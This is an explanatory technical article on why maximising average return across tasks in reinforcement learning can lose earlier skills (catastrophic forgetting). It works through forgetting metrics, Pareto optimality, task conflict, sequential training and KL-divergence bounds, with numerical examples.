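# Why Maximising Average Return Across Tasks Can Lose Earlier Skills in Reinforcement Learning

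## Tasks, returns and the measurement of forgetting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its best-known successes mostly involve an agent trained on one task. In robotics, game playing and language modelling, a single agent often has to perform many tasks, but training a neural network on a new task can destroy its ability to perform an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

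Suppose a robot arm learns to open a drawer, then to push a block to a mark. After the drawer training, it opens the drawer in 90 of 100 attempts and, without any practice, pushes the block correctly in 10, so its average success rate is 50 per cent. After the block training, it succeeds with the block 90 times in 100 and with the drawer only 50 times. The average has risen to 70 per cent even though the arm has become worse at opening the drawer. *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss on a real arm, whose controller was trained to get better at opening a drawer, then at moving a slider, then at switching on a light. Without a safeguard for the earlier skills, about half of the improvement was lost by the end.

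### Tasks and returns

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), defines a task as a single decision problem in the form of a stationary Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities of reaching each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, a discount factor γ, and a distribution of starting states. Changing the rewards makes a different task, even if the arm and the table stay the same. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy, so one set of weights often has to hold every skill.

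During one episode of a task the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A γ below 1 makes early rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, to borrow an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Chance plays a part in both the policy and the environment, so the thing to maximise is the expected return on task i, J_i(π). For k tasks the average return is

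J̄(π) = (1/k) × [J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + J_k(π)].

If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, then J_i is the probability of success. The success rates reported for a robot benchmark can therefore be read as returns.

Average return, a mean across tasks, is easily confused with average reward, which in reinforcement learning theory is the long-run mean reward per step within a single task. The agent in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maximises average reward. This objective suits tasks that never end, where total reward has no upper bound, as *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out. The distinction matters little when every episode lasts exactly H steps, because the best achievable reward per step is then the best achievable return divided by H. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic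 reinforcement learning* (2024) uses this relation to treat episodic problems as a special case of never-ending ones. When episodes vary in length, reward per step can be badly misleading.

Denker and Gepperth (2026), in *CRoSS*, ran into this with a simulated arm that learned to reach ten target positions in turn. At each step the reward was 1 minus the distance to the target, and an episode ended on arrival or after 30 steps. Success on the first target fell from 100 per cent to zero over the sequence. Reward per step on that same target finished between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on how much old data the agent stored, against 0.70 for an agent that had trained on nothing else. (Their success figures carry no storage size, so the two sets of numbers match only loosely.)

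For example, the hand might start 0.55 units from the target and move 0.1 per step, arriving when it is within 0.1 units. A policy that goes straight there collects 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and then 1, an average of 0.76 over five steps. A policy that gets within 0.15 units and then moves back and forth until time runs out averages 0.79 over thirty steps and never arrives. Summing the rewards instead of averaging them widens the gap to 23.6 against 3.8, since the longer episode has more steps. With rewards of this shape, return is a poor measure of skill, and researchers measuring forgetting on robots mostly count successes.

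### Joint and sequential training

An agent can learn the same set of tasks jointly or sequentially. In joint training, every phase includes data from every task, so J̄ can serve directly as the training objective, and a drop in drawer performance shows up in the next batch of drawer episodes. In sequential training, the agent practises on the drawer for a fixed amount of training, then moves on to the block, usually without access to the drawer and with few or no recordings of earlier practice.

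Surveys make much the same distinction under other names. For Khetarpal and colleagues, an agent in multi-task reinforcement learning has to perform well across a distribution of tasks, which can be done by training a single policy to maximise the average return on all of them. In continual reinforcement learning, the agent must also learn online, with limited resources, while the mix of tasks changes, and without direct access to all its previous experience. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe multi-task learning as a "timeless version" of continual learning, in which the agent handles a fixed, known set of tasks simultaneously. Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, attribute the difference to the multi-task agent's "constant access to all tasks". The labels can overlap. Khetarpal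 and colleagues also mention a common multi-task set-up in which tasks come one after another and the agent may revisit old ones, which most people would call sequential. Forgetting depends on which environments and data the agent can still use.

That access can be partial. Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw training samples, and it still holds samples from the old task after the task changes. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking manoeuvres in sequence, 500,000 steps each. PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, got drastically worse at perpendicular parking soon after the first switch. SAC, which uses a replay buffer, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, while the buffer still held enough samples of perpendicular parking.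 Both agents had the same task schedule, but SAC was in effect still training on the old and new tasks together. Tharwat and colleagues store far less, keeping only the first observation of each recorded demonstration, from which a learned simulator regenerates practice runs of the old tasks.

### The table of scores

Testing the agent on every task after each training stage shows how each skill changes. Let p(i,j) be the score on task j after training through task i, and arrange these scores in a table with a row for each i and a column for each j. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) built such a table for image classifiers in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, and Pan and colleagues use the same layout for reinforcement learning, with success rates or returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Row i gives the scores on all tasks after training through task i. Column j shows how the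 score on task j changes over time. The diagonal cell p(j,j) holds the score just after training on task j, the cells below it hold the scores after later tasks, and the cells above it hold the scores before any training on j.

Each cell is an estimate from a limited number of episodes. Denker and Gepperth test each earlier arm task with 20 episodes, and Tharwat and colleagues run 20 per task on the real robot. If the true success rate is one half, 20 episodes give a standard error of about 0.11, so a drop of 0.1 in a single run may be noise.

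Three quantities come out of the table. The final average performance is the mean of the last row:

A = (1/N) × [p(N,1) + p(N,2) + … + p(N,N)].

The forgetting on task j is the drop from the diagonal to the last row, F_j = p(j,j) − p(N,j), and average forgetting F is the mean of F_j over the first N − 1 tasks. The last task drops out because nothing comes after it. Now put p(j,j) − F_j in place of p(N,j) in the formula for A, and it becomes

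A = (mean of the diagonal) − ((N − 1)/N) × F,

a relation that Tharwat and colleagues also state. The final average is a difference between how well the agent learned each task and how much it then lost, and any number of pairs produce the same difference.

Papers define forgetting differently, and the differences can change a comparison. Wołczyk and colleagues divide by N instead of N − 1, which shrinks the figure for a ten-task sequence by a tenth. Pan and colleagues set negative values of F_j to zero, so that an improvement on one old task cannot cancel a loss on another. The identity above then no longer holds exactly. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), a paper on image classifiers, measures the drop from the best score the model ever had on the task. In its example, a model scores 0.7 on a task after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5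 as later tasks arrive. The model has forgotten 0.2 measured from the diagonal score of 0.7, or 0.3 measured from the peak of 0.8. For agents that start from a large pretrained model, Tharwat and colleagues add the change relative to that model, which also covers skills that were never a stage in the sequence.

Some authors prefer the term backward transfer, meaning the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. As Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it, backward transfer is forgetting with the sign reversed. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) uses backward transfer for improvements and forgetting for losses. It treats falling scores as only one view of forgetting, and its own theory concerns whether a learner's behaviour stays consistent from one update to the next. Scores are a cruder measure, since two quite different policies can succeed equally often, but researchers report them in nearly all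 experiments.

Forward transfer concerns the tasks ahead. The cheap version compares p(j−1,j), the score on task j just before training on it, with the score of an untrained agent. *CORA* (2021), a set of benchmarks, adopts a measure of this kind because the more exact alternative, a separate run on every task alone, effectively doubles the computation. Wołczyk and colleagues do pay for the separate runs. They average the agent's score over the whole period of training on task j, call that AUC_j, do the same for an agent that learns only task j, call that AUCᵇ_j, and define

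FT_j = (AUC_j − AUCᵇ_j) / (1 − AUCᵇ_j).

If the lone agent averages 0.5 over its training and the experienced one averages 0.6, forward transfer is 0.2, because earlier learning has closed a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. This version requires scores from inside each stage, so the table must have more rows than tasks.

Pan and colleagues name three aims behind these measures: stability, plasticity and scalability. Stability is the ability to retain old tasks while learning new ones, and it shows in how little the returns in each column fall below the diagonal entry. Plasticity is the ability to learn new tasks after earlier training, and it shows on the diagonal and in forward transfer. These two aims conflict, because holding the weights in place to preserve the drawer task also makes the block task harder to learn. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore measure both forgetting and intransigence,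 the shortfall on a new task compared with a reference model that had all the data throughout. An agent with a separate network for each task forgets nothing, but it isn't scalable because its memory use grows with every task.

Forgetting is undefined under joint training from the start, as Tharwat and colleagues note, because no task has its own stage from which to measure the drop. When tasks are learned in stages, a table with one row per task misses changes in score during a stage. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) introduced simple balancing tasks one at a time while agents kept training on all earlier tasks. They tested the agents every 15 steps just after each switch. With all four algorithms they tried, scores on old tasks fell sharply after at least one switch and then recovered partly or fully. When scores recover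 fully, a table filled in only at the end of each stage shows no loss.

### Two learners with the same average

Suppose two learners train on the same three tasks in sequence. Learner X reaches 0.9 on each task when it first trains on it, but ends with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Learner Y reaches only 0.7 on each task, but still has 0.7 on all three at the end.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
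| X, just after training on the task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X, at the end | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Y, just after training on the task | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Y, at the end | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both finish with an average of 0.7. Average forgetting on the first two tasks is 0.3 for X and 0 for Y, so the identity gives 0.9 − (2/3) × 0.3 = 0.7 for X and 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 for Y.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest that, when two models have similar averages, the one with better transfer is preferable. On backward transfer, that is Y. An owner who needs all three jobs done every day would probably agree, since Y's worst score is 0.7 and X's is 0.6. But X is better at learning new tasks. If a reference agent could reach 0.9 on every task, Y would fall 0.2 short in learning each one, and X would match it. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that an agent must stay good at everything it has ever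 done, and compare it to a person who learned tennis as a child and never kept it up. Low forgetting can also result from poor learning. An agent that scores 0 from start to finish forgets nothing, and in one of the simulated benchmarks of Tharwat and colleagues, an unprotected method lost only 1.6 points, largely because it had gained so little.

An agent can lose a skill while the return its designers maximise rises or holds steady. Joint and sequential training need separate explanations, because the old tasks may be in the objective in joint training but missing from it in sequential training. Another question is what changes when designers add retention to the objective, as a penalty or a constraint, and how much this limits new learning. Some agents trained on many tasks retain their skills, and those skills help one another, so any explanation of the losses must also cover these cases,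 in robot arms and video games as well as in large pretrained models.

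## What a higher average return does and does not guarantee

An agent can lose a skill because it sees too little of a task or because the optimiser stops at a poor solution. Maximising average return can also cause the loss by itself. This can happen even if every task stays available throughout training, the agent knows its exact return on each task, and the optimiser always finds the policy with the highest average return among those the network can represent.

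### Gains that pay for losses

An agent succeeds at three tasks with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. After more training, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but the agent now fails the first task in seven attempts out of ten.

If Δ_i stands for the change in J_i, the change in the average is

ΔJ̄ = (1/k) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_k),

so the average rises whenever the gains add up to more than the losses. In the example the gains come to 1.5 and the loss to 0.6. The agent could have dropped the first task completely, and the average would still have risen, to 0.6. J̄ depends on the current policy alone, whereas forgetting is a difference between two policies. From a rise in the average one can infer that at least one task has improved, but not which one, and not that the others have held steady.

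As the number of tasks grows, smaller gains on the other tasks can also offset a lost skill. If the score on one of k tasks drops from 1 to 0, the average recovers once each of the other k − 1 tasks gains 1/(k − 1). That is a gain of 0.5 each with three tasks, but only about 0.02 each with fifty, which is too small to notice in tests of 20 episodes per task. A high average gives only limited protection against such a loss. When no score can exceed 1, the other tasks contribute at most k − 1 to the total, so an average of J̄ guarantees a score of at least kJ̄ − (k − 1) on each task. An average of 0.7 over three tasks therefore guarantees only 0.1 on each. An average of 0.9 over ten tasks guarantees nothing, since nine perfect scores and a zero also produce it. With fifty tasks, the average must exceed 0.98 to guarantee a score above zero on every task.

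When most tasks are similar, maximising the average can produce a model that does poorly on an unusual one. Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021), in *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, built a toy problem in which each task is a point in the plane and the loss is the squared distance between that point and the model's output. Most of the points lie around (−1, 0), and a single outlier lies at (1, 0). Minimising the average loss gave a model that did well on the cluster and poorly on the outlier. With nine points at exactly (−1, 0), for example, the best output is (−0.8, 0), which gives a loss of 0.04 on each of the nine tasks and 3.24 on the tenth. Michel and colleagues expect the same of a language model that learns mostly Indo-European languages along with Mandarin or Finnish. Their toy problem involves no reinforcement learning, but averaging returns has the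 same effect, so nine variants of opening a drawer will outweigh one task of pushing a block.

When tasks have unequal rewards, gains on high-reward tasks can more easily make up for losses on the others. *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2024) describes an agent that must use one policy in three mazes, crossing one of four bridges in each to reach a prize. A different bridge is best in each maze, and the fourth is acceptable in all three. The policy with the highest average return takes the third bridge, which suits the third maze but gives very poor results in the other two. When the policy must also earn at least half the prize in every maze, the best choice is the fourth bridge, which does slightly worse than the best bridge in each maze. The prizes were 10, 100 and 1,000, so much of this result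 comes from the scale of the rewards.

### When one policy is best at everything

The average is safe if the agent never has to choose between tasks. Let J_i* be the highest return on task i that any available policy can reach, and suppose that a single policy π* reaches J_i* on every task. Take any positive weights w₁, …, w_k (setting them all to 1/k gives the plain average). For every policy π,

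w₁J₁(π) + … + w_kJ_k(π) ≤ w₁J₁* + … + w_kJ_k*,

because no term on the left can exceed its counterpart on the right. For π* the two sides are equal, so the right-hand side is the maximum of the weighted average. Now let π be any other policy that reaches this maximum. Subtracting one side from the other gives

w₁[J₁* − J₁(π)] + … + w_k[J_k* − J_k(π)] = 0.

No bracket can be negative and every weight is positive, so every bracket must be zero. Every policy that maximises the weighted average is therefore best on every task, so the agent cannot have done better on any of them under an earlier policy.

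The proof needs every task to have positive weight and the average to be maximised exactly. If the drawer task has weight zero, as any task does once it leaves the training schedule, its term vanishes and the proof no longer covers it. If the plain average over k tasks is within ε of its maximum, one task can be as much as kε below its own best. For example, an agent whose average over fifty tasks is 0.02 short of perfect may have lost one of them entirely.

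If the policy with the highest average return has lost a skill, then no available policy is best at every task. The tasks may conflict, meaning that they call for different actions in situations the agent cannot tell apart, and a larger network would not solve this. Alternatively, the network may be too small to represent a policy that does every task well.

*A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that tests conflict between tasks without a limit on capacity. The policy was a table with a separate entry for every move in every cell of a 10 × 10 grid. It had to serve four versions of the grid, each with its own goal (worth 1) and obstacles (worth −1), and its only input was its position. The learned policy reached all four goals when no goal in one version was an obstacle in another, and also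 when the goal of one version was an obstacle in another. When two versions each had their goal where the other had an obstacle, the policy could finish only three of the four tasks. The paper also points out that if the versions have no states in common, the problem splits into a separate problem for each task, and sharing a policy does not hurt performance.

The effect of limited capacity is easiest to see in a small linear network. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied prediction tasks that share a hidden layer of q units, with separate output weights for each of the k tasks. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at once, and minimising any weighted sum of the losses leads to that solution. They add that the same is true of non-linear networks that are wide enough. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete.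 The researchers fitted 100,000 models to robot-arm torque data, using three tasks, one hidden unit and randomly chosen task weights. Nearly all served one or two tasks well at the expense of the rest. Two algorithms that combine the tasks' gradients in other ways found balanced solutions that none of the weighted sums had reached. One unit for three tasks is an extreme shortage, and the experiment does not show how often large networks run short of capacity.

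### Pareto optimality

When tasks compete, researchers usually judge a policy by Pareto optimality. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the returns of all such policies make up the Pareto front. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat learning these policies as the goal of reinforcement learning with several reward functions, since generally no single policy maximises all of them.

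A policy that maximises average return across tasks is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If another policy did, its average would be higher, which is impossible. The same holds for a weighted average if all the weights are positive.

A higher average return is little help to someone who relied on the first skill. The earlier policy scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three tasks, and the later one scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Neither dominates the other, and both can be Pareto optimal. If the earlier policy is Pareto optimal, any policy with different returns, including any with a higher average, must do worse on at least one task, because otherwise it would dominate the earlier policy.

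Partly trained agents are rarely on the Pareto front, though, so they may be able to improve on some tasks without getting worse on others. Maximising average return can miss such improvements. Suppose the agent could move from its earlier policy to either of two others.

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
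| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

Among the three policies, A and B are both Pareto optimal, and A dominates the earlier policy. B's average is higher by 0.03, so the optimiser picks B and the agent gives up 0.6 on the first task. The optimiser would have picked A if no score were allowed to fall below its earlier level.

The shape of the front determines which optimum a set of weights selects. If the tasks share the same states and dynamics and differ only in their rewards, the returns that randomised policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners (*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, 2026). A weighted sum always has a maximum at one of the corners, and other points do equally well only when the weight vector is perpendicular to an edge or face containing that corner. A change in the weights may therefore leave the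 optimum where it is or move it to a distant corner where a different set of skills survives. Qiu and colleagues describe the solutions of a weighted sum as less controllable for this kind of reason.

Without randomised policies, weighted sums can also miss some of the best trade-offs between tasks. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which no choice of weights leads to some of the Pareto-optimal deterministic policies. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes the same point about supervised learning, where a weighted sum can find solutions only on the convex part of the front. A balanced solution may lie on a non-convex part, between two lopsided ones, where no weighting will find it. Hu and colleagues show that choosing at random between two networks makes the missing trade-offs reachable, because the expected loss is then a mixture of the two networks' losses. In reinforcement learning,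 this would mean drawing one of two policies at the start of each episode. A robot would then be good at the drawer on some attempts and good at the block on others, which few owners would count as having both skills.

### Two goals behind the same observation

Two tasks can conflict over a single decision. *Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that starts in the same room in two tasks and sees the same thing in both. The goal is in the room below in one task and in the room to the left in the other. The agent is not told which task it faces.

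Simplify this to a choice between left and right. The first task pays 1 for going left, the second pays 1 for going right, and the agent goes left with probability p. Its returns are J₁ = p and J₂ = 1 − p, and the average is

J̄ = ½ × [p + (1 − p)] = 0.5

whatever p is. An agent that has just mastered the first task has p = 1. It can slide all the way to p = 0, which is complete forgetting, without the average moving at any point. Pareto optimality does not help either, since every value of p is Pareto optimal.

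Now let the second goal pay 1.1. The average becomes

J̄ = ½ × [p + 1.1(1 − p)] = 0.55 − 0.05p,

which is highest at p = 0. The best policy on average never goes left. Compared with a policy that always does, it has gained 0.05 on the average and lost the first skill completely. A tenth more reward, perhaps an accident of how somebody wrote the reward function, decides which skill survives. Because the average is a straight line in p, the optimum lies at one end of it, just as the optimum on a polytope lies at a corner.

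Giving the agent a task label removes the problem. The agent can then go left with probability p₁ in the first task and p₂ in the second, so each task has its own variable and the average is ½ × [p₁ + 1.1(1 − p₂)]. The maximum is 1.05, at p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, where both tasks earn their full reward. This policy is the best one for both tasks, so by the earlier proof every positive weighting leads to it. Separate output heads also remove the problem. The network computes shared features and passes them to a different final layer for each task, and the agent acts through the head for the current task. The agent still has to find out which task that is, from a person, from the environment or from what happens during the episode.

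Kessler and colleagues call this kind of incompatibility "interference", but many authors reserve that word for harm that passes through shared weights. Such harm can occur even between compatible tasks, so "conflict" is the safer term here.

A reinforcement learning test used a simulated pendulum. One task rewarded the agent for holding it at +90 degrees and the other for holding it at −90 degrees, and the tasks alternated every 20,000 steps until the agent had trained on each three times. An agent with a single policy and a replay buffer shared between the tasks learned to hold the pendulum at 0 degrees, which is wrong for both.

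In the pendulum task, maximising average return leads to a compromise instead of an extreme, unlike in the left-or-right example, because the reward has a different shape. In the standard version, the penalty grows with the square of the angle between the pendulum and its target. With targets at +90 and −90 degrees, the squared error at 0 degrees is 8,100 in both tasks. At +90 degrees it is zero in one task and 32,400 in the other, an average of 16,200. The middle position has the better average, so the resulting policy misses both targets by 90 degrees.

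The larger test used small mazes in which the agent sees only the squares nearby and earns a reward only for reaching a green tile. Two mazes can look the same at the start. The agents trained on five mazes in turn, for 750,000 steps each, and went through the sequence three times. One set had five mazes with a wall to cross, and the other had three of those and two in which the agent needed a key to open a door. OWL, the proposed method, has one head per task, penalises changes to the shared weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and empties its replay buffer at every task switch. The table gives the median final score over ten runs.

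| Agent | Five wall mazes | Three wall and two key mazes |
|---|---|---|
| One head, shared replay buffer | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, told which task it faces | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, choosing a head by itself | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| One head and one buffer per task | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The single-head agent failed even though its buffer held 4 million steps, enough to keep experience from all five mazes throughout. The agent in the bottom row also had data from every maze, but it had separate heads and solved nearly everything. The two agents also store their data differently, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of separate heads, and the single-head agent's results varied widely (the upper end of the range for the wall mazes was 0.61). Still, the results fit well with the argument that one set of shared features can serve all five tasks once the outputs are separate.

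OWL's shortfall has a different cause. It had no old data to train on, and removing the penalty on its shared weights lowered its score on the wall mazes from 0.85 to 0.45, so part of the loss was ordinary forgetting. Without a task label, OWL tried its heads during the episode and favoured those that predicted the rewards best. Its score on the wall mazes was then nearly a third lower than with the label.

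### When the average is the right objective

The average can still be a good objective. Suppose a warehouse robot receives one job at a time, each of k kinds is equally likely, and failure is equally bad for every kind. The robot's expected return on the next job then equals J̄. Its manager should accept the trade from 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, because the robot will complete 70 per cent of its jobs instead of 40. If some kinds of job come up more often, the average should be weighted by their frequency.

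The average is also easy to work with. A weighted sum of several returns is the return of an ordinary decision problem with a single reward, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. This requires only the gradient of the sum, which takes one backward pass through a neural network, while many rival methods need a separate gradient for each task. Once the returns are on a common scale, a gain of 0.1 counts the same on every task. Without that scaling, the plain average favours whichever task has the largest rewards.

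Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the plain sum with several of these rival methods. Their reinforcement learning tests used the 10-task and 50-task versions of Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. After normalising the rewards, enlarging the replay buffer and adding a standard penalty on large weights in the policy network, they found no method that did significantly better than the plain sum. On 50 tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three of the rivals needed more than a week. This is a strong practical case for the average, but they compared the methods by average success rate across tasks, which would not show whether a method had improved some tasks at the expense of another.

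Whether average return is the right objective depends on what the user wants from the agent. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who cares about time, cost and comfort. If the traveller can express these preferences as a weighted sum, conventional methods are enough. If the preferences are not linear, for instance because a trip that is too slow is useless however cheap it is, a weighted sum cannot capture them. The same is true of an agent's skills when each is worthless below some minimum level. If a household robot no longer turns off the stove, superb cooking does not make up for it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that some objectives are equally important and that an agent should not trade them off freely.

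Hayes and colleagues also object to engineers fixing the weights in advance, because an engineer who does so is guessing at what users will prefer and how the agent's behaviour will respond to the weights. They would rather show users each available policy's return on every objective and let them decide. In the example of policies A and B, users would see that gaining 0.03 in average return means losing two-thirds of the first skill.

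## Why training on one task at a time leaves earlier tasks unprotected

In joint training, an agent may lose one skill while making larger gains on other tasks, but its lower return on the lost task still counts in the average. In sequential training, losing an old skill usually doesn't reduce the objective, because the objective no longer includes the old task.

### A weight of zero

While the robot practises task k, every episode comes from task k and the optimiser uses those episodes to raise J_k. Written as a weighted average over all the tasks so far, the objective of stage k is

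0 × J₁(π) + … + 0 × J_{k−1}(π) + 1 × J_k(π).

Maximising a weighted average is safe when one policy is best at every task, but the proof requires every weight to be positive. If the drawer task has zero weight, the robot can lose that skill even when the two tasks are fully compatible. Suppose its network can represent three policies.

| Policy | Drawer | Block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
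| B | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.91 |

During block training, policy C beats policy A because a gain of 0.01 on the block task outweighs any loss on the drawer task. Policy B ties with A, although A dominates it, so without C, training could end at B, which is not Pareto optimal.

The same thing happens at the scale of one update. Let θ be the network's weights and α a small step size. The update adds α∇J_k to θ, so J_k changes by about α∇J_k · ∇J_k, which cannot be negative. An earlier return J_i changes by about α∇J_i · ∇J_k, which can be positive or negative, depending on how the network shares its weights between the tasks. Training doesn't compute ∇J_i during stage k, so nothing in the update favours a positive change over a negative one.

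Some of the drawer skill may well survive, because block training starts from the weights learned on the drawer, and many changes to how the robot handles blocks have little effect on how it handles drawers. But this depends on where training starts and how soon it stops. The objective does nothing to protect the drawer skill, however long the robot trains on the block.

### What an update does to an old task

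The performance difference lemma gives the exact size of the loss. *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single-step form of the lemma that suits language models, where the prompt is the situation and the complete response is one action. The same form works for the robot if a whole attempt counts as one action.

Let π_ref be the reference policy, a copy of the agent saved at the end of task i. On an input x from that task, it succeeds with probability p_ref(x). The advantage of a response y is its reward minus this baseline:

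A_i(x, y) = R_i(x, y) − p_ref(x).

A correct response to a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly 90 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.1, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9. The lemma states that

J_i(π) − J_i(π_ref) = the average of A_i(x, y), with x drawn from task i and y drawn from the new policy π.

This follows because averaging the reward R_i(x, y) in this way gives J_i(π), and averaging the baseline p_ref(x) gives J_i(π_ref). In tasks with many decisions, the general version sums the advantages over the states the new policy visits in each episode.

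Suppose half the drawers are loose and half are stiff. The reference policy opens 95 per cent of the loose ones and 85 per cent of the stiff ones, so its return is 0.9. After block training, the robot opens 90 per cent of the loose ones but only 10 per cent of the stiff ones, for a return of 0.5. The expected advantage is −0.05 on loose drawers and −0.75 on stiff ones, and the average is −0.4, which equals the change in return. To preserve the skill, the robot has to keep this average at zero or above.

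Estimating the average return across tasks requires running the new policy on inputs from the old task and scoring its responses with the old task's rewards. Block training only provides the new policy's responses to block scenes, scored by block rewards. Giving rare cases more weight can often correct for data drawn in the wrong proportions, but the data must include at least some of those cases, and block training includes no drawer scenes. Old recordings alone are not enough either, because they show how the reference policy behaved. Testing the new policy on old inputs is fairly easy for a mathematics problem with a checkable answer and hard for a physical drawer.

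### How far a policy can drift before a skill is at risk

Even without new scores from the old task, one can check how much the agent's behaviour there has changed. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that a small enough change in behaviour limits how much reward the agent loses on the old task. They study a model that writes a response of H tokens (words or pieces of words) and receives one reward at the end. B is the largest difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so B = 1 for right-or-wrong answers.

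Fix a prompt x from the old task. Let P be the reference policy's probability distribution over complete responses and Q the new policy's. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of responses. If correct answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct answers are one such set, so the success rates differ by at most TV(P, Q). For rewards with range B,

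|average reward under P − average reward under Q| ≤ B × TV(P, Q).

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, over responses drawn from P, of log[P(y)/Q(y)]. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates it to total variation:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).

This inequality holds for each prompt. It also holds on average over prompts, with the average KL in place of the KL for one prompt, because the mean of square roots never exceeds the square root of the mean.

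The last step deals with length. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the KL between complete responses is the sum of the KLs at the H positions. Each of these compares the two policies' choice of next token after a beginning written by the reference policy. If D is the mean KL per token, the total is H × D, and

|J_i(π_ref) − J_i(π)| ≤ B × √(H × D / 2).

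For right-or-wrong rewards and 100-token responses, the bound becomes √(50 × D), where D is the mean KL. A mean KL of 0.0002 limits the fall in success rate to √0.01 = 0.1. A mean KL of 0.02 gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1.

These are small amounts of drift. If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, a KL of 0.0002 would correspond to a change in one word's probability from 50 to 51 per cent, and a KL of 0.02 to a change from 50 to about 60 per cent. Longer responses allow even less drift, and with 1,000 tokens the KL per token has to stay below 0.00002 to limit the loss to 0.1.

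A policy can come very close to the bound. Suppose the whole drift of 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02 falls on one two-way choice that decides whether the answer is right. Success can then drop from 50 to 40 per cent, almost exactly the permitted 0.1. But a policy that only swaps one synonym for another can have a large KL and succeed just as often. A small KL on the old task therefore rules out a large loss, while a large KL is compatible with a large loss or none. The bound limits changes in either direction, so keeping the KL small also limits how much later training can improve the old skill.

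The derivation applies only to prompts from the old task and the beginnings of responses that the reference policy wrote for them. Many training methods for language models already include a KL penalty, but they compute it on prompts from the current task. For the robot, such a penalty would restrict its behaviour in front of blocks, where it needs to change, and would not limit drift in front of drawers. Luo, Wang and colleagues explain that a KL computed on current data can replace one computed on old-task data only if the two tasks have similar inputs. In their experiments, the current-task penalty slowed new learning and did not reliably reduce forgetting.

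### Averaging over every task so far

An obvious reply is to change the objective. At stage k the agent could maximise the average over all k tasks it has met, and the earlier ones would regain a positive weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues write down a close relative of this, in which the agent maximises

J_k(π) − λ × Σ_{i<k} [J_i(π_i) − J_i(π)].

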